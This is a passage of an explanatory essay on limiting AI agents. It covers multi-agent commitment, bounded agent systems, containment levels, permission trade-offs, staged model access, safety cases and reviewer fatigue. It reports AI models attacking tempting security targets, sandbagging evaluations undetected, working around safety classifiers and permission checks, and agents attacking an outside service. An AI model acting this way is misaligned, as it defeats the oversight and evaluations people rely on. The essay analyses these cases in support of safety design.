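The inequality from the single-agent argument still holds for any fixed behaviour by Blue. If Blue were going to drive straight regardless, losing the steering wheel would lower Red's score by one point. Red gains only because Blue responds to the loss, so Blue must know about it and want to avoid a crash. If both drivers lose their steering wheels, they crash and score nothing.

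Software agents can get into the same position. Suppose two companies' agents compete for the last delivery slot at a warehouse, and the booking system gives it to nobody if both insist. One company, worried about mistakes, takes away its agent's permission to give up a slot. If the other agent knows this, it has good reason to yield whenever they compete. The company meant to make its agent less capable, but has strengthened the agent's bargaining position.

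So it matters which option the operator removes. If Red can't drive straight, Blue can safely drive straight, and Red scores only 1. An operator who wants to reduce an agent's power over others should be more willing to remove its ability to insist than its ability to back down. Limiting an agent's information can also increase its power over others, because an agent that can't receive messages can't receive threats, and others may have to adapt to it.

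In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action. Hammond and colleagues note that the ability to make commitments, if used carefully, generally strengthens whoever has it. It can make promises believable, but also threats. As a warning, they cite Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Because the system operated automatically, it made the threat more credible but left little chance to correct a mistake.

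### Controlling only some of the agents

An operator often has to deal with agents that belong to someone else. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) studies what a designer can do when they choose how some agents behave and can influence the rest only through those agents.

In one example, robots in a warehouse borrow tools. A rule requires every robot to return its tools to the right place, and the designer's own robots always obey it. Then a company brings in a robot that saves time by leaving tools lying around. The rule has made the obedient robots easy to exploit, because the new robot can count on them to put their own tools back.

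Brafman and Tennenholtz model such encounters as a prisoner's dilemma. If two robots both follow the rule, each gets 2 points. If only one breaks it, that robot gets 10 and the other loses 10. If both break it, each loses 5. The designer can't stop the newcomer from breaking the rule, but can make some of its own robots punishers, which stop cooperating once they learn of a violation.

Suppose a fraction $x$ of the robots the newcomer meets are punishers and the rest always cooperate. A robot that cheats every time expects $10(1-x) - 5x$ points per encounter, and following the rule would give it 2. Cheating stops paying when

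$$10(1-x) - 5x < 2, \quad \text{that is, when } x > \tfrac{8}{15} \approx 53\%$$

So the designer needs more than eight punishers for every seven robots that only obey. A harsher punishment would reduce the number of punishers needed. If a cheat lost 100 points against a punisher instead of 5, punishers would only need to make up about 7% of the robots.

The punishers are hard-wired to punish cheats, even though they may lose points by doing so, and everyone knows this. As in Chicken, this lack of choice makes the threat believable. If it deters every robot from cheating, no punisher has to carry it out.

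But the threat works only if the newcomer's designer knows about the punishment and wants the highest expected payoff. A poorly designed robot or a language-model agent that has lost track of its instructions might ignore it. The punishers also have to learn about violations and be able to respond to them. Limits that make an operator's own agents safer can therefore leave it with less control over other people's agents. For example, the warehouse robots can't deter anyone if their cameras are too blurred to show a missing tool, or if they have no option to stop cooperating.

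Brafman and Tennenholtz also considered an uncontrolled agent that learns from experience instead of calculating its best move. A controlled "teacher" tries to guide it by changing the rewards for its actions. In the easiest cases, the teacher can do the same thing every time, such as blocking another robot whenever it heads the wrong way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the teacher has to adapt to what the learner does. Teaching is impossible in some cases, such as when the wrong action always earns the learner at least 5 points and the right one never earns more than 3.

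Companies control the agents around them to very different degrees. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can change the whole system alone. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. The company can control the connection between its records agent and its mail agent, but not whether two suppliers' agents compare the replies it sends them and work out its prices.

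### The case for many narrow agents

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026) that developers should build groups of deliberately limited agents instead of relying on ever more capable general ones. They favour multi-agent systems as a safety measure, though the problems described so far might be reasons not to use them that way, or at all.

An agent is bounded, relative to a set of goals, if some constraint keeps it from achieving all of them perfectly. A calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but is bounded if the goals include proving theorems. So a bounded agent can be very good at a few things. In a bounded multi-agent system, the designer limits each agent on purpose and also designs the connections between them.

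Hyland and colleagues propose rules for both:

- **Scope.** The designer specifies what each agent may observe, what it may do and what it is meant to achieve. No single agent should have the lethal trifecta.
- **Interfaces.** Each agent accepts and returns only specified kinds of information. The system records where information came from and what each agent did with it.
- **Channels.** Agents communicate in a form that people can read and monitor. Their messages should not become a private code.
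- **Coordination.** The orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, also has limits. It may need a narrow mandate, a second orchestrator to check it, or a person to approve important decisions.

Without the rule about coordination, a company that had carefully restricted ten agents could easily make the mistake of giving an eleventh access to all their information and tools so that it could manage them. The eleventh would then have the combined access that the company had denied to each of the ten.

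Much of the safety case is about inspection. A tester can check a narrow agent against a short list of what it may receive, return and use. The operator can also observe, block or record what happens at the connections between agents. If something goes wrong, the operator may be able to use the records to find which agent or connection was responsible, and repair that part without stopping the rest. A narrow agent also needs less private data. Hyland and colleagues add that narrow agents may be less likely to scheme because their capabilities are limited.

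The argument about inspection is stronger than the one about scheming. Many products that contain "specialised" agents give the same general-purpose model different instructions and tools. A mail agent may have only a few tools, but the model behind it may know as much about hacking or chemistry as any other copy. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether developers should build bounded agents from scratch or constrain a general model. Developers who constrain a general model face the earlier problem that skills are harder to verify than tools.

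Hyland and colleagues also explain why a group could be safer than one general agent with the same useful abilities. They divide ability into several dimensions, such as reasoning, coding, planning and tool use. A task needs a certain amount of each, and too much of any one makes harmful behaviour possible. A general agent must handle many different tasks, so it will have more ability than it needs for most of them. An operator could instead choose specialists that together have just enough ability for the task.

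They admit that this picture assumes harm requires too much of a single ability. A combination of limited abilities may also be enough, as in the price list leak. The records agent's permission to read and the mail agent's permission to send were both modest, and the leak required only a connection between them.

Hyland and colleagues accept several other objections. A group's behaviour may be harder to predict than one model's, though they think people can read messages between agents more easily than a model's internal calculations. Some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide and require a general agent. Agents may imitate or flatter one another, or lose the differences that made them useful. Agents may also work together to bypass safeguards designed for single models.

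Dividing the work also doesn't always separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, since some abilities, such as planning, help with both. In such cases, Hyland and colleagues recommend separating the parts of a possible harm, such as knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposing an action from approving it. This works only if the agent that approves a proposal doesn't make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. They recognise that redundancy depends on agents failing independently, and that shared training data or tools can undermine this. The Colombian test suggests that using several current models doesn't guarantee such independence.

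The paper sets out a position and a research programme but doesn't test a complete system of this kind. Hyland and colleagues say that the field still needs a way to predict how limited abilities combine, and that the most important open problem is developing a theory of when a group outperforms a single system. Without such predictions, a designer can state each agent's limits precisely and still not know the group's limits.

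### Limits on the whole system

Hyland and colleagues thus accept most of the warnings from Hammond and colleagues and from Tomašev and colleagues. They differ mainly in the kind of system they have in mind. Narrow agents make a system safer if the limits also apply to what the agents can do together and the operator controls every channel between them. If the limits apply only to individual agents, dividing the work may hide a dangerous capability without removing it.

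An operator can check permissions by drawing a map of the system, with a point for each agent, file store and outside contact, and arrows showing where information can flow. If a path leads from a confidential price list to a supplier, the agents together may be able to leak the list, regardless of each agent's individual permissions. The operator can then remove a connection on the path or put a checker there. The map must include shared calendars, folders and anything else through which one agent can affect what another observes.

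Limits on quantity should also apply to the group. A cap of twenty guesses per agent weakens every time somebody starts another agent. If the lock accepts only twenty guesses a day from everyone combined, the number of agents doesn't matter. The same is true of a spending limit set by the bank instead of in each purchasing agent's settings.

Tomašev and colleagues want a boundary around the whole group as well. They propose markets in which agents trade services inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person would check their outputs before these affected the real world. Agents inside the boundary could still combine their abilities in unexpected ways, but they would have fewer ways to do harm. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single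 measure to be enough, so they add monitoring, regulation and safeguards on individual agents.

An operator can do all of this only while it controls the whole system. Under federated governance, it depends on other organisations to apply the rules to their agents. In an open environment, it can restrict its own agents' contact with strangers or try to change the incentives of the strangers' agents, as in the warehouse, but it can't set a limit on the group. The case for many narrow agents is therefore much stronger in a company's internal system than on the open internet. Even there, the operator has to get the isolation right. The agents in the July incident were in one company's own tests, where control over the channels should have been easiest.

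Copies of one model are likely to share errors, which makes them poor checks on one another. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may also coordinate more easily because their goals are less likely to differ. An operator who wants one agent to check another would do better to use models from different developers, and to measure how often they fail on the same cases.

Finally, the operator has to test the agents together, connected as they will be in use, and repeat the tests when those connections change. Retesting is easy to neglect. Someone would probably ask whether it was safe to give the mail agent a new tool, but letting it read a calendar that the records agent also uses might look like a routine change of settings.

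## What limits cost in usefulness and how to set them

Almost every limit that keeps an agent from doing harm also keeps it from doing some useful work. Agents finished fewer ordinary benchmark tasks with Progent or CaMeL in place. MONA rules out some excellent strategies, and removing medicine from the training data made models slightly worse at biology. How much usefulness an operator should give up depends on how likely the agent is to disobey.

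### The stunting dilemma

According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom pointed out that a system becomes just another "dumb" piece of software if its designers stunt it too much, but can overcome its handicaps if they stunt it too little. It could be hard to find a level between the two.

*Superintelligence 13* asks whether it helps or hurts that an AI will probably have many abilities at different levels. One commenter proposed an AI that never sees program code. It could work as a service robot, and if it got onto the internet, it would need weeks to learn how to break into other computers. The commenter accepted that it would have limited use but thought it would be a safe place to start. Another commenter doubted that designers could keep an AI from understanding programs, because analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence.

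Competition makes the dilemma worse. If a cautious company sells a heavily limited assistant, its customers may switch to a less limited one, and then the caution protects hardly anyone. If the cautious company succeeds, rivals may conclude that they could do even better with fewer limits.

The dilemma is milder when a limit is selective, like the filter on the confidential price list. A limit makes an agent much less useful when its work requires the same ability as the harm.

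### One skill for attackers and defenders

Finding security flaws is such an ability, because defenders repair the flaws they find and attackers exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released that September, on 20 serious flaws that had recently become public. Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning them into working attacks. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI is disclosing these to the software's maintainers, so the discoveries that helped the attack should also lead to repairs.

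Removing this skill would take it away from defenders too. Developers can instead try to allow some uses and block others. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version of Astra will review and patch code but refuses to write a program that demonstrates an attack. Defenders sometimes need such a program to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

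One published figure gives an idea of how often limits make a model less useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists requests about computer security, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* reports Anthropic's statement that at least 95% of sessions never used the weaker model.

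Most of the affected users were probably doing nothing wrong. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the safeguards affect exactly 5% of sessions, including all the malicious ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, they affect 50, of which 49 are legitimate. The share of malicious sessions is an assumption, but the result will be similar whenever attackers are rare.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

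A limit also inconveniences the people who work with it every day. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sort containment, their word for boxing, into three levels by how much inconvenience developers would have to accept. They had in mind a laboratory trying to build an AGI.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple to set up and convenient to use | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual computers |
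| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude as working without it | Keeping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs; live outside supervision, tested with drills; specialised hardware |
| Heavy | High enough that a developer in a race would fall behind | Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order; keeping the AI's computation encrypted throughout; putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible |

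Heavy containment is for a superintelligent system. Its designers have to assume that the system will find any theoretically possible way out, so they need strong theoretical reasons to believe there isn't one. Babcock and colleagues don't expect light containment to hold such a system. Light containment is for groups that don't believe they are close to an AGI, and is meant to keep a system from escaping before they notice that they have made a breakthrough.

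The trade-off between security and usability is less simple than it looks in the table, because people work around limits that annoy them. A strict limit can therefore protect less than a milder one that people leave switched on. Babcock and colleagues worry that when a container becomes too hard to use, a researcher will break something essential to its security to get on with the job. They expect this mainly when the container doesn't work with the researchers' usual tools or is tedious to configure.

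Engineering can also reduce how much usefulness is lost to security. A container that runs fast but doesn't support the researchers' favourite software counts as medium containment, and would become light containment once somebody fixed the compatibility problem. This is why Babcock and colleagues wanted the work to start early.

Limits on information can also get in the way of alignment. A laboratory might hide books on psychology and negotiation from an AI to make it worse at manipulating the staff. But an AI meant to learn what people value needs information about their preferences, which could also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues think there may be a body of information that is enough for learning human values but too little for manipulating people. They expect, though, that teaching an AI human values will make it harder to hide information useful for manipulation, and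 that laboratories will need other protections.

Events in 2026 give some support to the prediction that responsible developers will accept moderate sacrifices. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. But OpenAI accepted these delays after an incident, and the prediction was about what developers would do before one.

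### Choosing between three sets of permissions

Suppose the company with the office assistant is choosing between three sets of permissions. With broad permissions, the assistant can open any file and write to anyone. With medium permissions, it can open only the accounts folder and write only to registered suppliers. With narrow permissions, it can only draft replies for an employee to check and send.

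The company estimates the following amounts per project, in thousands of dollars. It always gets the benefit but suffers the harm only if the assistant disobeys.

| Permissions | Benefit | Harm if the assistant disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 80 | 200 |
| Narrow | 30 | 10 |

If $p$ is the probability that the assistant disobeys during a project, the expected values are

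$$V_{\text{broad}} = 100 - 1{,}000p, \qquad V_{\text{medium}} = 80 - 200p, \qquad V_{\text{narrow}} = 30 - 10p$$

Broad and medium permissions are equally good when $100 - 1{,}000p = 80 - 200p$, which gives $p = 20/800 = 2.5\%$. Medium and narrow permissions are equally good when $80 - 200p = 30 - 10p$, which gives $p = 50/190 \approx 26\%$. Broad permissions are therefore best when $p$ is below 2.5%, medium permissions when it is between 2.5% and about 26%, and narrow permissions when it is higher.

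| Probability of disobedience | Broad | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 78 | 29.9 |
| 10% | 0 | 60 | 29 |
| 40% | −300 | 0 | 26 |

The permissions, benefits and harms are the same in every row, and only the company's view of the assistant's obedience changes. How much to limit the assistant therefore depends on the evidence about its obedience. With narrow permissions, the company loses about two-thirds of what the assistant could earn if it thinks that $p$ is 1%, but they are the only worthwhile choice if it thinks that $p$ is 40%.

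The same numbers show how much the evidence itself is worth. At $p = 10\%$, the best the company can do is choose medium permissions and expect 60. Suppose it could find out for certain, before each project, whether the assistant would disobey. It would then give an obedient assistant broad permissions and get 100, and give a disobedient one narrow permissions and get $30 - 10 = 20$. On average it would get

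$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 20 = 92$$

So perfect evidence would be worth 32 per project, which is more than the assistant earns under narrow permissions.

Real evidence is less conclusive. An assistant that disobeys in 2.5% of projects has about a 5% chance of passing 119 independent tests, since $0.975^{119} \approx 0.049$. The company would therefore need about 119 tests without a violation before it could be reasonably confident that broad permissions were the best choice. The tests would have to resemble real projects and give the assistant a real opportunity to disobey.

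OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. It gave its models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity test and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, which the models could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging about Astra, but neither figure is a suitable value of $p$ for an office assistant, because OpenAI designed the tests to tempt the models and ran them without the safeguards it uses in production.

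### When expected values mislead

The calculation assumes that the company can make up for a loss on later projects. If the harm is irreversible, there may be no later projects. Suppose that $p$ is 2%, and that a loss of $1 million would bankrupt the company but a loss of $200,000 would not. For a single project, broad permissions are slightly better than medium ones, at 80 against 76. But a company that uses broad permissions for 100 projects has an 87% chance of going bankrupt. On average it will get through about 43 projects, counting the one that ruins it, and earn about $43 \times 80 \approx 3{,}500$. With medium permissions it would complete all 100 and expect to earn 7,600.

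Some harms are worse than bankruptcy because they fall on people who never agreed to the risk, or because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. For such harms, setting a maximum acceptable probability and comparing benefits only among the options that stay below it makes more sense.

Expected values also look more precise than they are when nobody knows $p$, and here underestimating $p$ loses more than overestimating it. If the company believes $p$ is 2% and chooses broad permissions, but $p$ is really 10%, it gets 0 per project instead of 60. If it believes $p$ is 10% and chooses medium permissions, but $p$ is really 2%, it gets 76 instead of 80. The difference between losing 60 and losing 4 is a good reason to choose the tighter limit while there is little evidence about $p$.

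Even the developers don't put a number on $p$. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An operator who had set permissions by the earlier rating would have had to reconsider them without knowing how much $p$ had changed.

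An estimate of $p$ based on an agent's clean record under narrow permissions may also be too low for broad ones, because broad permissions would give the agent more to gain by disobeying.

### Staged access in 2026

Developers face a similar choice about their users. Hospitals and security firms that a developer has vetted are much less likely to be attackers than unknown users are, so it makes sense to allow them more. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic released their most capable models in this way.

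OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and developing ways to exploit them, without human help. OpenAI initially offered the advanced security features only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to other defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for cyber defence. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced security requests, and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

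OpenAI said it expected these safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. The restrictions also cost the company some business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Waiting also has a downside for the public because, in OpenAI's view, such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them.

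Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it says have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. When it published the system card on 1 September, Anthropic had a verification programme for the life sciences and said one for cybersecurity would follow soon.

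Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, but its safeguards still block some harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at security work than its predecessor. Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the change partly as a response to customer feedback.

Anthropic also shares the stronger version's abilities without giving people direct access to it. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use the product and benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but they can't ask the model for anything they like, so the setup limits the action space rather than the skill.

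Staged access lets a developer loosen a limit for one group at a time and watch what happens. But it relies on safeguards around a model that has the full capability, so it wouldn't help if somebody stole the weights. It is also mainly meant to stop malicious users. Vetting a hospital can show that it is very unlikely to misuse Mythos 5.1, but not whether the model will stay within its authorised scope there.

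### Safety cases based on limited capability

A developer releasing a model may have to convince others that the remaining risk is acceptable. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. In a case based on limited capability, the claim is that the model can't do some harmful thing. Goemans and colleagues, for example, have written a template for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

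The developer first has to show that its tests cover the harm. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use substitute tasks and have to argue that a model that fails these would also fail at the real attack. If the tests miss an easier route to the same harm, a model could fail them and still cause it.

Next, the developer has to show that the model fails because it lacks the ability. Testers should give it good tools, try different prompts and fine-tune it, as a determined attacker might. They also have to rule out sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, which is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade its monitors. Even so, they weaken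 any argument that relies on the model's reasoning to show that it tried its best.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 of a developer's independent tests, so the developer might conclude that it can't do the task. Someone who makes 100 attempts with the same model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model will have millions of users, a few hundred failed tests are weak evidence that none of them will succeed, unless each attempt is expensive or a single failure would expose the attacker.

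Finally, the claim has to stay true after release. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it. New prompts, fine-tuning and added tools can bring out abilities that the original tests missed. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. The office assistant's safety case would therefore need updating whenever the supplier replaced the model or the company connected a new tool.

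In its assessment of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic can therefore use the inability argument only for new weapons. For known weapons, it has to rely on safeguards and on control over who gets access.

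OpenAI is in the same position with Astra's cybersecurity skills. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is incapable, and has to show that the safeguards work and that the model will not take harmful actions by itself. Capability-based safety cases are most useful for weaker models, and each holds only until a model gains the ability it rules out.

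### Approval requests that nobody reads

Asking a person to approve risky actions seems like a good compromise because the agent keeps its broad permissions and someone can still stop it. Both Progent and KAIROS can use a human reviewer this way. When the monitor for Astra pauses a task, OpenAI may also ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex, to review the action before the model continues.

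The difficulty is that nearly all the actions are harmless. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 within the company, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored completions. An employee who had to approve every completion and read 200 a day would take at least 50 working days, on average, to reach one such case, and by then might be clicking "approve" out of habit.

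Babcock and colleagues similarly warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms. Bostrom also thought developers might lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

The permission example shows how much depends on the reviewer's attention. Suppose $p$ is 5%, so that broad permissions are worth 50 per project and medium permissions 70. The company adds an approval step to the broad permissions, which costs 10 in working time. If the reviewer reads a fraction $f$ of the requests and stops every harmful action among them, the expected value is

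$$V = 100 - 10 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000(1-f) = 90 - 50(1-f)$$

With a reviewer who reads everything, this is worth 90, more than any of the original options. At $f = 60\%$ it is worth 70, the same as medium permissions with no reviewer. At $f = 10\%$ it is worth 45, so the company would do better to drop the approval step, and better still to switch to medium permissions.

The company should measure $f$ rather than guess it. Babcock and colleagues recommend testing human supervision with varied drills, so the company could occasionally insert a fake harmful request and record whether the reviewer stops it. It can also ask for approval less often, for example only when the agent needs new permissions, as with Progent. A firm rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts also leaves the reviewer with fewer requests and more time for each.

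### Could a limit wrong the agent?

The costs discussed so far fall on people, but a limit might also harm the AI system if it had interests of its own. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that efforts to make AI safe could easily mistreat systems that merit moral consideration. They count a system as meriting moral consideration if, on our evidence, it has a non-negligible probability of having morally important interests.

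Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain who probably has conscious experiences. The company that makes her follows the safety rules by confining her, watching her, secretly placing her in virtual environments to test her, and modifying her goals. Most people would think it deeply wrong to treat a human this way. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They extend the concern to advanced successors of today's language models.

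Bradley and Saad focus on alignment because it is the leading approach to safety, but they note that limiting or controlling an AI's capabilities could also lead to mistreatment. Stunting the AI seems an obvious example. If it is wrong to keep a child ignorant so that she stays easy to manage, it may also be wrong to do this to an AI with comparable interests.

The objection is more serious for some limits than for others. Taking a mail tool away from an assistant is more like withholding the keys to an office than like damaging a mind. Leaving virology out of the training data takes nothing from the system, because it never had the knowledge. Removing an ability that a system already has, or isolating the system from all contact, is harder to defend. Limits may be kinder than alignment training in one respect, because a limited system can keep its own goals.

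There is little evidence about what current models would prefer, or whether they have preferences that matter morally. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and reports mildly positive answers. When the model had to choose between measures for its own welfare, it most often favoured receiving information, such as being consulted about versions of itself with the safeguards removed. But its most frequent concern in these interviews was that its answers might be unreliable, because training could have taught it to sound content.

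An operator who takes this possibility seriously can choose the least intrusive limit that gives enough protection. For the office assistant, that would usually mean restricting its tools before altering the model. A tool restriction is also easier to reverse if the operator later learns that it was unnecessary or wronged the system.
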